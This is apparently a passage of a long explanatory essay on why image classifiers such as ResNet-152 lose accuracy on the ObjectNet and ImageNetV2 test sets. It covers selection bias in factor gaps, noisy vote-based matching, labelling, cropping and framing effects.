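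Independent sources of variation combine roughly by adding their squares, so subtracting the false gap from the published one does not give the real gap. For example, a false gap of 12 points and a real gap of 9 produce a measured gap of about 15, because 12² + 9² = 15². On these figures, the real gap is between 0 and 9 points for background and about 11 or 12 for viewpoint. If the levels are evenly spaced and the published rotation gap is left unchanged, the total gain falls from 25 points to between 16 and 20.

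The figure for rotation is harder to interpret. With 50 rotations, a class has about three pictures of each. By chance alone, the best rotation would usually have all three pictures classified correctly and the worst would have none, for a gap of about 90 points. The published gap is only 20 points, so Barbu and colleagues must have grouped or averaged the rotations somehow. They mention that some classes lack certain rotations and that the last bins contain few pictures. If they used five or six groups of equal size, chance alone would produce a gap of about 20 points. Errors in the recorded rotations, by contrast, hide part of the real effect.

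The table shows what the different assumptions imply for ResNet-152. All rows assume that the factors do not interact.

| Assumption | Gain from the best conditions | Resulting accuracy | Drop left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bad level, the others equally good | 9 points | 38% | 31–36 points |
| Evenly spaced levels, corrected for chance in background and viewpoint | 16–20 points | 45–49% | 20–29 points |
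| Evenly spaced levels, gaps as published | 25 points | 54% | 15–20 points |
| Evenly spaced levels, added as log odds | 27 points | 56% | 13–18 points |
| One good level, the others equally bad | 41 points | 70% | 0–4 points |

An easy way to avoid the bias is to split the pictures of each class into two halves, sort the rooms by accuracy on one half, and measure the gap on the other. A room that came first by luck will then score no better than the rest on average. The remaining gap is, if anything, a little too small, because luck in the first half sometimes puts the rooms in the wrong order. Another check is to shuffle the room labels at random within each class and sort again, many times. The shuffled labels carry no information, so they produce the gap to expect from chance with these classes and numbers of pictures.

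Background may still affect accuracy, as Xiao and colleagues found in their cut-and-paste experiments, which did not involve any sorting by result. But ObjectNet's four rooms vary less than the backgrounds in those experiments. An ImageNet mug may stand on a café table or in front of a plain white sheet, and neither setting is like any of the four rooms. Moving from a white sheet to a cluttered kitchen could lower accuracy even if objects were equally hard to recognize in a kitchen, a bedroom and a washroom, and ObjectNet's background factor would not measure that loss.

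The effects also differ between networks. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) reports tests on ObjectPose, a set of pictures of objects in unusual poses. Replacing the background with plain grey lowered the accuracy of most networks but raised that of the best ones. Rotating the background while keeping the object upright lowered accuracy somewhat, but only for the weaker networks. The factor breakdown of ResNet-152 may therefore be a poor guide to the other five models in the ObjectNet study, even though their accuracy dropped by about the same amount.

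### Choosing the favourable conditions

The restored accuracy looks like stronger evidence than the gaps, because it does not depend on adding up separate effects. If a classifier did as well on ObjectNet's upright chairs in living rooms as on similar ImageNet pictures, cameras and lighting could not have lowered its accuracy much on those pictures. Reviewer 2's inference would then be sound, at least for the net effect of everything the designers did not control.

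However, the inference is valid only if the conditions were chosen without looking at the results. Barbu and colleagues describe the subset as the better-performing conditions, which suggests that they chose them by accuracy. Chance differences in accuracy would then raise the subset's score, just as they create a gap between rooms sorted by accuracy, and the effect grows as the pictures are divided into smaller groups.

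Each of the 12 combinations of room and viewpoint has about 13 pictures per class. If neither factor had any effect and the classifier's true accuracy was 29% throughout, the best of a class's 12 combinations would still score about 49% on average. Dividing each combination into four groups of rotations leaves about three pictures per cell, and the best cell would score about 90%, well above ResNet-152's accuracy on ImageNet. The finest division has 600 cells for about 160 pictures, so most cells are empty, hardly any contain more than one picture, and choosing the best cell amounts to choosing a picture that the classifier got right.

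Barbu and colleagues may have used a much coarser selection, which would have reduced the role of luck, but a reader cannot tell without the procedure and the resulting accuracy. A cleaner test would have people name the usual room, pose and viewpoint for each class before anyone sees the classifier's answers, and then measure accuracy on the matching ObjectNet pictures. Even if the cells were divided into 16 groups, the matching group would have about 10 pictures per class, or more than 1,000 in total, and the margin of error on their combined accuracy would be about 3 points.

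The classes with very low scores limit how much a single factor can explain. If ResNet-152 got under 5% of plates right overall and the four rooms had equal numbers of pictures, it got under 20% right even in its best room. The limit for the best of the three viewpoints is 15%, if those also had equal numbers of pictures. If ResNet-152 recognises most of the plates in ImageNet, neither the mix of rooms nor the mix of viewpoints can fully explain why it fails on those in ObjectNet. A combination of factors still could, as could a difference in which objects are labelled as plates in the two sets.

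### The missing regression

Every ObjectNet picture is labeled with its class, room, viewpoint and requested rotation, so anyone can run a classifier on the set and relate its errors to these factors. A regression could use all the factors at once, and optionally their interactions, to predict whether the classifier gets a picture right. This would replace the sorted gaps with estimates that have margins of error. Nobody appears to have published such a regression for ObjectNet.

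The closest attempt, by several of the same researchers, is *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, 2023). They used regression to predict how long people need to see an ImageNet or ObjectNet picture before they recognise the object. Their predictors were three measures computed from a network, not ObjectNet's rooms, viewpoints and rotations. They also compared the viewing times with the ImageNet-X factor labels and found no correlation. That result concerns human difficulty, so it does not show which conditions cause a classifier's errors.

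ObjectNet is large enough for a useful regression. The shared classes contain roughly 18,000 pictures, or 120 for each combination of rotation and viewpoint, so the margin of error for each combination is about 8 points. Sorting the rotations into three equal groups, by how far they turn the object from its usual position, would give about 2,000 pictures for each combination of group and viewpoint and cut the margin to 2 points. That would be enough to detect an interaction like the one in the invented example with upright and tipped objects.

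The model would have to let the effect of a room differ by class, since the sorted gaps came from such differences. A common way is to treat the class-specific effects as draws from a normal distribution and estimate its spread. This pulls the estimates for individual classes towards the average, so that a room that scored well by chance doesn't look better than it is. The regression should also account for who took each picture, if that is known. The 50,000 pictures came from fewer than 6,000 people, and pictures from the same home share a camera and often the same light. Treating them as independent would make the margins of error too small.

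Such a regression would still describe only ObjectNet. Calculating a composition share would also require factor labels for ImageNet, which are missing. Many ImageNet pictures show outdoor scenes or plain backgrounds that fit none of the four rooms, so the regression would provide no estimate for them.

### What retraining can show about the cause

Retraining the network's last layer on ObjectNet pictures raised accuracy by 10 points with 8 pictures per class, but with 64 per class it was still about 20 points or more below the level on ImageNet. This is evidence against a uniform difference between the collections that a new last layer could correct. If ObjectNet were hard only because phone pictures have duller colours than Flickr pictures, for instance, a few examples should have been enough for the network to adjust.

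It is much weaker evidence that rotation, viewpoint and background cause the drop. Accuracy would also stay low if the main cause were something that nobody controlled, such as blur or dim light. The last layer can only reweight the features that earlier layers extract, so it cannot recover useful features if blur or dim light destroys them. Variation in the objects themselves would also keep accuracy low, since eight mugs cover neither all the designs that people own nor 50 rotations.

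Retraining the whole network, rather than only its last layer, might have recovered more accuracy. Kornblith and colleagues compared the two approaches for 16 networks on 12 image collections, and full retraining beat a new classifier on fixed features in 179 of the 192 combinations. They also found that four choices in how a network is trained on ImageNet changed its ImageNet accuracy by less than one point, but changed how useful its fixed features were about as much as replacing the best network with the worst. The result of retraining only the last layer therefore depends partly on the network as well as on the new pictures.

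ImageNet features can also help little on a dataset that does not deliberately vary pose or background. On Stanford Cars, a set of pictures of car models, Kornblith and colleagues' best network reached 93.3% accuracy when pretrained on ImageNet and 92.7% when trained from scratch. Telling similar car models apart apparently requires details that networks do not learn from ImageNet. Something similar could be true of some household objects.

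The gain on ObjectNet is not directly comparable to the 37-point gain on other collections. On those collections, the networks had to learn new sets of classes, and Barbu and colleagues seem to measure the gain starting from one picture per class. For the shared ObjectNet classes, the starting point of 29% came from a last layer that had already learned those classes from ImageNet's large training set, so there was less to gain from eight more pictures. The experiment with all 313 classes is closer to the usual situation, but 200 of those classes are absent from ImageNet, so a drop cannot be calculated by subtracting its results from an ImageNet score.

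Retraining the last layer raised ResNet-152's accuracy from 29% to 50%, a gain of 21 points and about half of what it had lost. The retraining pictures had the same mix of rooms, viewpoints and rotations as the test pictures, but they also had the same kinds of phones, homes and objects, and the same criteria for what belongs in each class. The network could have learned from any of these. If the new last layer could choose only among the 113 classes, it also had fewer possible wrong answers than the original layer, which had 1,000 classes.

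A variant of the experiment could separate some of these causes. The last layer could be retrained on pictures from kitchens, living rooms and bedrooms, or on equally many pictures from all four rooms, and tested on washroom pictures in both cases. If accuracy rose just as much without washrooms in the training set, the gain would have come from something all the rooms share, such as the cameras or the class definitions. Leaving out some rotations instead would show whether the network had learned to handle unusual poses or had only adapted to the collection. Outside researchers would need another exception to ObjectNet's ban on training to run these tests, whereas the regression requires only an unchanged classifier's predictions.

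## Why did accuracy fall on ImageNetV2, where nothing was varied on purpose?

Most of the drop on ImageNetV2 probably comes from a flaw in how its makers matched it to ImageNet. They wanted new pictures that people would recognise as readily as the old ones, but they judged this from about ten votes per picture, and the pictures they chose were harder to recognise than the votes indicated. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that this flaw accounts for about 8 of the 11.7 percentage points of accuracy that classifiers lost on average. It is still unclear what makes the new pictures harder.

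### Copying the recipe

Recht and colleagues modeled ImageNetV2 on ImageNet's validation set, not its training set. The validation set's source was easier to match because nearly all of its pictures come from Flickr, while the training pictures come from several search engines.

ImageNetV2's makers searched Flickr for pictures from the year starting on 11 July 2012, the day after the final data release for the 2012 contest, and added a second year for classes with too few good pictures. They avoided the years ImageNet had used because its makers might already have taken most of the good pictures from that period, and some of the rest might be near-duplicates of pictures in ImageNet. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's relevance ranking might use a classifier trained on ImageNet, which would have favoured pictures that are easy for such classifiers.

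This produced 208,145 candidates. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw pages of 48 pictures, each page with the definition of a class, and ticked the pictures that showed that class. At least ten workers judged each picture. Every page included some original validation pictures, so the same people rated old and new pictures under the same conditions. The share of workers who ticked a picture is its selection frequency.

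For each class, Recht and colleagues sorted the old pictures into five bins by selection frequency and drew ten new pictures in the same proportions. If 40% of the old goldfish pictures had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new ones came from that bin. The 10,000 new pictures had an average selection frequency of 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the old ones.

The researchers then reviewed all the new pictures themselves, next to old ones of the same class. Over 33 rounds, they replaced wrong pictures, near-duplicates and pictures that looked untypical of ImageNet. At one point, about half of the great white shark pictures showed museum models or statues, so they replaced some of these with pictures of live sharks. The review raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used network, by about 4 points, so it did not cause the drop. But it shows how much a series of small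 judgements can change a score.

The best model's top-1 accuracy fell from 82.9% on ImageNet to 72.2% on ImageNetV2. ResNet-152 fell from 78.3% to 67.0%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. The best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a drop equal to about five years of progress.

### Chance and overfitting

Recht and colleagues divide the drop into three parts. Let S be the old test set and S′ the new one. D stands for all the pictures that the original procedure could have produced, and D′ for all those that the new procedure could have produced. With A for a classifier's accuracy,

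A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)].

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, which arises if researchers have tuned their models to the particular pictures in the old test set, making the old scores too high. The middle bracket is the distribution gap, which arises if the two procedures produce different kinds of pictures. The last bracket is the generalization gap, which here is only the random sampling error in the new set.

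Sampling error is far too small to explain the drop, since even the 99.99% margin of error for 10,000 pictures is at most 2 percentage points.

Overfitting to the old test set was the more serious suspicion. Researchers had compared models on the same 50,000 validation pictures for years and kept whatever scored best. If this had inflated the scores, later models should have benefited most, and their progress should have shrunk or vanished on new pictures. Instead, the ranking hardly changed. ResNet-152 came 21st on both sets and AlexNet 64th on both. The top-1 accuracies also lay close to a straight line:

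new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

The 95% interval for the slope is 1.07 to 1.19. A model that scores 60% on the old set would score about 46% on the new one, a drop of 14 points, while a model that scores 80% would score about 69%, a drop of 11. Better models lost less accuracy, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they had overfit more to the old set.

A slope above 1 does not rule out some overfitting. A harder test set with correct labels tends to produce a slope above 1, because a perfect classifier would lose no accuracy on it. Overfitting could lower that slope and still leave it above 1.

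The slope also can't rule out overfitting that affects all models equally. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that if tuning on the test set had inflated every score by about the same amount, the ranking and slope would look the same. They suggest that a proper test would require pictures from the original collection that nobody had used.

Another of their experiments also gives some evidence against this possibility. They trained ResNet-50 five more times, each time holding out a different 50,000 training pictures and training on the validation pictures instead. If years of tuning had made the validation pictures unusually easy, the network should have done worse on the held-out ones. Its top-5 accuracy was 92.5% on the validation set and 92.5% to 92.7% on the five held-out sets, but 84.7% on ImageNetV2. The check is imperfect because training pictures come from more sources and may be slightly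 easier, and because researchers also tune their models to learn the training set well.

The same team could retrain models more easily for CIFAR-10.1, its copy of CIFAR-10, because the pictures are so small. The researchers tried many settings for a VGG network to see whether the usual ones suited only the old test pictures. The network had lost about 8 points on the new set, and the best settings they found raised its accuracy there only from 85.3% to 85.8%.

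This leaves the distribution gap as the likely main cause. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) later tested 204 models on ImageNetV2. For the 78 with standard training, accuracy on ImageNet predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. Models trained on far more data did slightly better than predicted, though not always. EfficientNet-L2, one of the best, was trained on an extra 300 million pictures, and its accuracy fell by 7.5 points instead of the predicted 8.6. So whatever makes the new pictures harder affects very different networks in much the same way.

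### Three test sets from one pool

The set described so far is MatchedFrequency, which is what people usually mean by ImageNetV2. Recht and colleagues built two other test sets from the same Flickr candidates. For Threshold0.7, they drew ten pictures per class from those with a selection frequency of at least 0.7. For TopImages, they took the ten pictures per class with the highest selection frequency. They checked the labels in all three sets by hand.

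| Test set | Average selection frequency | Change in top-1 accuracy from ImageNet | Change in top-5 accuracy from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | 0.73 | −11.8 points | −8.2 points |
| Threshold0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points | −1.2 points |
| TopImages | 0.93 | +2.1 points | +1.8 points |

All three sets came from the same source, with the same search terms, workers and instructions, yet average top-1 accuracy is 14 points higher on the easiest set than on the hardest. That gap is about as large as the accuracy range among all the tested convolutional networks that improved on AlexNet. A benchmark score therefore depends heavily on how strictly the makers filter correctly labelled pictures.

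Some of the accuracy drop on ObjectNet could also come from a difference in filtering. ObjectNet's checkers filtered images less strictly than ImageNet's makers did, and this difference is not one of ObjectNet's named factors.

The table also shows that the models did 3 points worse on Threshold0.7 than on the original validation pictures, even though the Threshold0.7 pictures had a much higher average selection frequency (0.85 against 0.71). Either the new pictures were harder in some way that the workers' votes did not reflect, or the votes made them look easier than they were.

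### Matching on a noisy measurement

Engstrom and colleagues showed that the votes could be misleading, because ten votes give only an estimate of a picture's true selection frequency, the share of all possible workers who would tick it. If 60% of all workers would tick a picture, it still has about a one in six chance of getting eight or more votes out of ten.

Such errors go both ways and cancel out over a large group of pictures, but only if nobody used the votes to choose the group. The raw Flickr results contained many poor pictures, while ImageNet's makers had already filtered theirs. A Flickr picture with eight votes is therefore more likely than an ImageNet picture with eight votes to be a hard picture that gained votes by chance.

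They compare this to matching two piles of coins, one of rigged coins that always land heads and one of ordinary coins. Someone looking for matches flips every coin ten times and keeps the ordinary ones that land heads each time, about one in a thousand. These have the same record as the rigged coins, but about half of their later flips will be tails. Even careful study of the first ten flips cannot reveal the mistake. In the same way, the 0.73 average could not show that the new pictures were harder, because it came from the votes that Recht and colleagues had used to choose them.

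A simple model shows how large the effect can be. It describes true selection frequencies with beta distributions, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Beta(α, β) has a mean of α/(α + β). Suppose that the raw pool follows Beta(α, β) and that the target, ImageNet, follows Beta(α + 1, β), which has a higher mean. Each picture gets n votes. The makers then draw pictures from the pool so that each number of votes is as common in the new set as in ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues prove that the true selection frequencies in the new set are a mixture of the two distributions:

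matched set = n/(n + α + β) × target + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × raw pool.

With α = β = 2 and ten workers, the target has a weight of 10/14 (71%) and the raw pool 4/14 (29%). The target's mean is 0.600 and the pool's is 0.500, so the matched set's true mean is 0.571. Its average on the ten votes used for matching would still be 0.600, so its makers would think it matched the target.

The error comes mainly from including too many hard pictures. In this example, a picture that only 10% of workers would tick gets into the matched set about twice as often as it should, and one that 90% would tick gets in 13% less often than it should. Using 40 workers instead of ten would raise the target's weight to 91% and the true mean to 0.591, but no finite number of workers would remove the error completely.

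The values of α and β are only illustrative, but Engstrom and colleagues also found signs of the problem in the original votes. Without any matching, accuracy on the Flickr candidates was 20.8 points lower than on ImageNet. Matching on five votes per picture reduced the gap to 14.0 points, and matching on ten reduced it to 12.2. The gap was still shrinking with each added vote, so using more than ten votes would probably have reduced it further.

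They then repeated the matching with five of the votes and checked the result with the others. The chosen pictures had an average selection frequency of 0.71 on the first five votes, the same as ImageNet, but only 0.69 on the others.

In another check, they removed the least recognisable candidates from the pool before matching, again judging by votes not used for matching. The resulting set had almost the same selection frequency on the matching votes as one drawn from the full pool, but accuracy on it was about 3 points higher. If ten or fewer votes were enough for a good match, removing those candidates should have made little difference to accuracy.

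### Measuring again with 40 workers

To find out how much of the drop this explains, Engstrom and colleagues collected 40 new votes on each picture in ImageNetV2 and in a sample of ImageNet's validation set. Workers saw pictures from both sets mixed on the same page and could not tell which set each came from. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. This put ImageNetV2 4.5 points behind, although it had been 2 points ahead in the original votes.

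Both averages were higher than in the original votes, probably because the new study paid workers more and accepted only those with a good record. The same workers judged both sets, so these changes are unlikely to have caused the difference between the two averages.

The next step resembles the split into a composition share and a remainder, with selection frequency as the factor. Engstrom and colleagues grouped the ImageNetV2 pictures by their number of votes, from 0 to 40, and measured a classifier's accuracy in each group. They then averaged these accuracies, weighting each group by its share of ImageNet instead of its share of ImageNetV2. This reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7.

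Forty votes still give a noisy measurement, so this first correction is too small for the same reason that the original matching failed. To estimate the remaining error, Engstrom and colleagues used the jackknife, a standard statistical method that repeats the calculation with one vote left out and uses the change in the answer to extrapolate to an unlimited number of votes. This lowered the remaining drop to 4.6 points. They note that the error seems to shrink slightly faster than the rate assumed in the jackknife, so even this correction is probably too small.

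Their final method models the true selection frequencies directly. It fits a mixture of three beta distributions to each set's votes and a smooth curve for how accuracy on ImageNetV2 rises with true selection frequency, allowing for the randomness of 40 votes.

| Correction for selection frequency | Drop that remains |
|---|---|
| None | 11.7 ± 1.0 points |
| Reweighting by the 40 votes | 5.7 points |
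| Reweighting plus jackknife | 4.6 points |
| Model of true selection frequencies | 3.6 ± 1.5 points |

By the last estimate, composition accounts for 8.1 points, or about 70% of the drop. The margin of 1.5 points covers chance variation in the data but not errors in the form of the model. However, Engstrom and colleagues report that the results changed little when they gave the model more or fewer parameters.

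The true remainder may be even smaller. The model assumes that workers are interchangeable, but some tick more boxes than others whatever the picture shows. This makes the votes noisier than the model predicts, so the correction may be too small.

ImageNet's pictures also went through two rounds of judgement, one by the workers who approved them for the original collection and one by other workers who rated them years later for the comparison with ImageNetV2. The new pictures went through only the later round. If people's idea of what counts as a throne, for example, changed in between, ImageNet's pictures meet both standards, while the new ones may meet only the later one. Engstrom and colleagues expect this to make ImageNet's pictures easier, but correcting for it would require more information about the original vote.

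The correction also weakens the argument against overfitting. Engstrom and colleagues calculated a slope of 1.13 ± 0.05 before correcting for selection frequency and 1.01 ± 0.09 afterwards. A slope of 1 means that progress on ImageNet carries over fully to new pictures. But the corrected margin includes slopes as low as 0.92, at which about 2 of the 26 points that separate AlexNet from the best model on ImageNet would not carry over. The results rule out overfitting as the source of most of the progress, but not as the source of a little of it.

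### What selection frequency leaves open

Unlike viewpoint or background, which a photographer can choose, selection frequency measures how people react to the finished picture. Anything that makes an object hard for both people and networks to recognise lowers it, whether the object is small, dark, half-hidden or an odd example of its kind. A doubtful label also lowers it. For example, workers in the original study often confused the class "nail" (the metal fastener) with fingernails.

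The 8.1 points therefore come from differences between the two sets that people notice too. Matching on selection frequency adjusts for many of these factors at once without identifying any of them. Recht and colleagues made the same point about their own three test sets, and suggested object size, photographic filters and unusual poses as possible causes. The other 3.6 points come from something that affects networks but not the workers' votes, or from errors in the estimate.

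The ImageNetV2 team does not appear to have published a direct reply to Engstrom and colleagues. The closest thing to one is *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020), a study that all four team members worked on. Five people trained for the task and then labeled 1,000 pictures from each set, choosing among all 1,000 classes. An answer counted as correct if it matched any label that applied to the picture.

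| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five trained people | 91.9–97.3% | 91.1–96.7% | −0.5 to 0.9 points |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 8.4 points |
| Best network tested | 95.5% | 89.6% | 5.9 points |

Shankar and colleagues conclude that people have no trouble with the change from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, so the networks' drop is a real weakness. Crowd workers ticked the new pictures less often, but their task was different, so the two findings need not conflict. The crowd workers had only a definition and a link to Wikipedia, and they judged a page of 48 pictures at a time. The five trained people, who helped write the study, had practised on thousands of pictures and could use a 400-page guide to the classes. A picture that is less obvious at a glance may still give a trained person little trouble. Each person's scores also have margins of error of 1 to 2 points, so a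 small drop in human accuracy is still possible.

The two studies answer different questions. Engstrom and colleagues show that ImageNetV2 is harder than the original test set, though its makers meant the two to be equally difficult, so most of the drop is not evidence that classifiers fail on new pictures of the same difficulty. But the extra difficulty lowers the networks' accuracy much more than trained people's, so a user who wants a system to match those people still has reason to worry about the drop.

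### Describing the difference in words

In *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for the visual difference directly with a system called VisDiff. It captions small random samples from the two sets, and the language model GPT-4 suggests differences based on the captions. VisDiff then uses CLIP, a network that scores how well a text fits a picture, to check each suggestion against all the pictures, and ranks the suggestions by how well they separate the sets.

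The description that best separated ImageNetV2 from ImageNet was "photos taken from Instagram". Differences within single classes partly fit this description. ImageNetV2's dining table photos more often include people posing for the camera, and its hand-held computers more often show apps such as Twitter and WhatsApp. Its pictures of the horizontal bar in gymnastics include scenes from the 2012 London Olympics, which took place after ImageNet's images were collected. Other differences, such as more East Asian buildings among the palaces and more night scenes among the piers, have no obvious link to social media.

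Dunlap and colleagues suggest time as a possible cause of the drop. According to Flickr's records, 72% of ImageNetV2's pictures date from 2012–2013 and 28% from 2013–2014. Instagram grew from 50 million users to 300 million between 2012 and 2014, and the style of photographs may have changed with it. Recht and colleagues had expected their short search period to keep such changes small.

However, VisDiff ranks differences by how well they separate the sets, not by how much they affect accuracy, so a highly ranked difference may have no effect on a classifier. VisDiff can also miss differences. Its first suggestion was right 61% of the time on the hardest part of a benchmark with known answers.

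Dunlap and colleagues measured the effect of one feature, the presence of people. In ImageNet classes where about half the pictures include a person, ResNet-50 got 67.2% of the pictures with people right and 70.0% of those without. For ResNet-101, the figures were 68.8% and 72.3%. If these gaps hold for ImageNetV2, the presence of people can explain only a small part of the drop. Given ResNet-101's gap of 3.5 points, raising the share of pictures with people by 20 percentage points would lower accuracy by 0.2 × 3.5, or 0.7 points. Going from no people to people in every picture would lower it by only 3.5 points.

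Results from Taori and colleagues make it less likely that accuracy fell mainly because ImageNetV2's pictures were blurrier or noisier than ImageNet's. If that were the cause, models that cope well with artificial blur and noise should lose less accuracy on ImageNetV2. They tested models on dozens of artificial corruptions, including blur, noise, fog and heavy compression. How well a model withstood these corruptions correlated only weakly (0.24) with how much better it did on ImageNetV2 than its ImageNet score predicted. Artificial blur may differ from real blur, so this does not rule out image quality as one cause among several.

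The difference may also be too subtle to describe easily. For CIFAR-10.1, Recht and colleagues trained networks to distinguish pictures in the new test set from those in the old one. The best network was right 53.1% of the time, barely better than guessing, yet typical classifiers lost about 8 points of accuracy on the new set. *AutoSciDACT* (2025), a paper on detecting shifts in scientific data, does report a clear statistical difference between the two sets.

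The two findings are compatible, because a difference too small to identify individual pictures can still show up across 1,500 of them. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) describes a second copy, CIFAR-10.2, for which different people picked the pictures. It attributes the shift in both copies to changes in how people filtered the pictures.

Flickr's dates can be used to test whether accuracy fell on ImageNetV2 because its pictures are newer. If changes in photographic style made newer pictures harder, accuracy should be lower on pictures from 2013–2014 than on those from 2012–2013. The comparison has to be made within each class, because Recht and colleagues added the later year only for classes short of good pictures, and those classes may be harder for other reasons.

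## How much of the drops comes from labels, framing and scoring?

Apart from pose, viewpoint and room, a classifier can lose accuracy because the object is small in the frame, the official label is wrong, or its prediction matches a second object in the picture. On ObjectNet, cropping each picture to its object recovers 10 to 15 points of the 40-to-45-point drop, and possibly more. On ImageNetV2, accepting any valid label removes perhaps 3 to 6 points of the roughly 12-point drop, if the same team labels both sets in the same way. Larger estimates for ImageNetV2 rely on labels that different teams made by different procedures.

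### Cropping ObjectNet's pictures

Most ImageNet pictures show a single object close up, while ObjectNet pictures often show the object among other things in a room. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, argued that Barbu and colleagues had therefore tested programs that can only name one object on a detection task, which requires finding objects in a scene. He drew a box around the labelled object in each of the 18,574 ObjectNet pictures from the 113 classes shared with ImageNet, then ran six networks on the boxed regions.

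With his code, accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher on the boxes than on the whole pictures. For bananas it rose from 26.88% to 70.3%. His scores on whole pictures were lower than those of Barbu and colleagues, possibly because he did not combine a network's answers over several altered copies of each picture. His scores on the boxes were only 10 to 15 points above their published ones, which leaves 25 to 35 points of the drop. His earlier *ObjectNet Dataset* (Borji, 2020) more generously assumes that cropping would add 30 points to the best published results, which would still leave at least 15 points.

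Cropping removes other objects, indicates which object the label refers to, and enlarges that object. These networks take images of a small fixed size, typically 224 by 224 pixels, so an object that filled a tenth of the photograph gets about ten times as many pixels after cropping. Cropping also removes most of the background, which is one of ObjectNet's named factors. The points that Borji recovered therefore overlap with the 16 to 25 points estimated earlier for background, rotation and viewpoint, and the two figures cannot be added.

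Object size alone can have a large effect. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) found that objects fill about half of an ImageNet picture on average. They cut out the box around each object, used software to fill the hole, and pasted the box at three sizes onto either its own background or one from another picture. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 that scored 76.13% on the unaltered pictures.

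| Share of the picture that the box fills | Own background, centre | Own background, corner | Random background, centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 65.87% | 64.16% | 46.58% |
| 9/64 | 56.46% | 52.47% | 28.44% |
| 1/16 | 38.62% | 32.53% | 8.71% |

Shrinking a centred object on its own background lowered accuracy by 27 points, while moving it to a corner lowered accuracy by 2 to 6. A random background lowered accuracy by 19 points when the object was large and by 30 when it was small. If ObjectNet's objects are smaller than ImageNet's, its room backgrounds may lower accuracy more than the same rooms would in close-ups.

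In this experiment, smaller objects also have less detail, so the table does not separate size from resolution. Borji's crops have a similar problem, because the enlarged objects also have more detail. A tester could separate the two by shrinking each crop to the number of pixels that the object had in the whole picture, then enlarging it again. The gain from cropping would come from removing clutter if accuracy stayed high, and from the extra detail if accuracy fell back.

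### An unnamed factor or a flaw in the test?

Whether small objects and clutter are a flaw in the test set depends on what the score is meant to predict. Accuracy on cropped pictures is the relevant figure for a robot whose software first finds each object and crops the picture to it. A program that labels whole photographs has to handle small and crowded objects, so for that use the drop is real, but Barbu and colleagues attributed too much of it to rotation, viewpoint and background.

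Object size counts as a factor in the accuracy drop from ImageNet to ObjectNet because the two sets probably have different mixes of sizes. It is also unusually easy to study, though nobody appears to have calculated how much of the drop comes from the difference in mix. ImageNet's validation images all have bounding boxes, and Borji published his boxes for ObjectNet, so a tester could sort both sets by object size and do the calculation with either set as the reference.

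Borji's comparison was uneven because it used cropped ObjectNet pictures but uncropped ImageNet ones. Tight crops lower accuracy on ImageNet. When Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, cropped each validation picture to its largest labelled object, four ordinary networks lost 9 to 11 points. Some of that loss comes from stricter scoring, since any valid label counted for the whole picture but only the largest object's labels counted for the crop. Still, cropping both sets might narrow the gap further than Borji's figures suggest. A better comparison would crop ObjectNet's pictures more loosely, so that objects fill about the same share of the frame as in ImageNet.

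Scoring against a single label can mark a correct answer wrong. If a picture shows a mug next to a banana and its label is "banana", a classifier that answers "mug" gets no credit. ObjectNet doesn't list the other objects in its pictures, so nobody can count these cases. But top-5 accuracy, which gives credit if any of the classifier's top five guesses matches the label, fell just as much as top-1 accuracy. This suggests that naming another object in the picture is not the main cause of the drop. Borji objects that all five guesses may be visible objects other than the labelled one, but this can happen only in crowded pictures.

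Wrong labels and unrecognisable objects probably affect few pictures. While drawing the boxes, Borji found wrong labels, objects hidden by the hand that held them, a printer in near darkness and a tennis racket that he considered extremely hard to recognise, but he did not count these cases. In a pilot study by Barbu and colleagues, people who listed the objects in a picture included the labelled one about 95% of the time. All such problems together would then affect about 5% of the pictures, though the people saw whole scenes and could use the context.

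### Zoom, picture shape and class names

Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, tested framing without drawing boxes. They showed a classifier 324 versions of each picture, combining 36 zoom levels with 9 positions, and counted the picture as correct if the classifier got any version right.

| | ImageNet, standard framing | ImageNet, best of 324 | ObjectNet, standard framing | ObjectNet, best of 324 |
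|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.75% | 96.78% | 36.18% | 76.83% |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.75% | 97.19% | 30.89% | 79.28% |
| CLIP | 75.03% | 96.78% | 66.32% | 93.13% |

Best-of-324 scoring is very lenient, since 324 different guesses would be enough to name all 113 shared classes. Even so, the networks trained only on ImageNet had more than a fifth of ObjectNet's pictures that they got wrong in every framing, compared with about 3% of ImageNet's, so bad framing cannot explain the whole drop. CLIP, which learned from internet pictures and captions, lost only 9 points with standard framing.

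ObjectNet's phone pictures are also unusually long and narrow, with side ratios of 2:3 or 9:16. The standard procedure scales a picture's shorter side to 256 pixels and crops to the central 224-pixel square. This keeps 57% of a 3:4 picture but only 43% of a 9:16 one, so an object near the end of a tall picture may be cropped out. The damage is limited because most of ObjectNet's objects are near the centre. Taesiri and colleagues found that, on ObjectNet, the best accuracy for crops at the centre was up to 23 points higher than for crops elsewhere, compared with 1 to 5 points on ImageNet. Zooming in on the centre raised the accuracy of all the ImageNet-trained networks.

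Choices of this kind can shift scores by several points. ResNet-50 scored 36% on ObjectNet in the standard framing, but Barbu and colleagues reported 29% for ResNet-152, a larger network in the same family that does better on ImageNet. The two teams may have resized the pictures differently or let the networks choose from different sets of answers.

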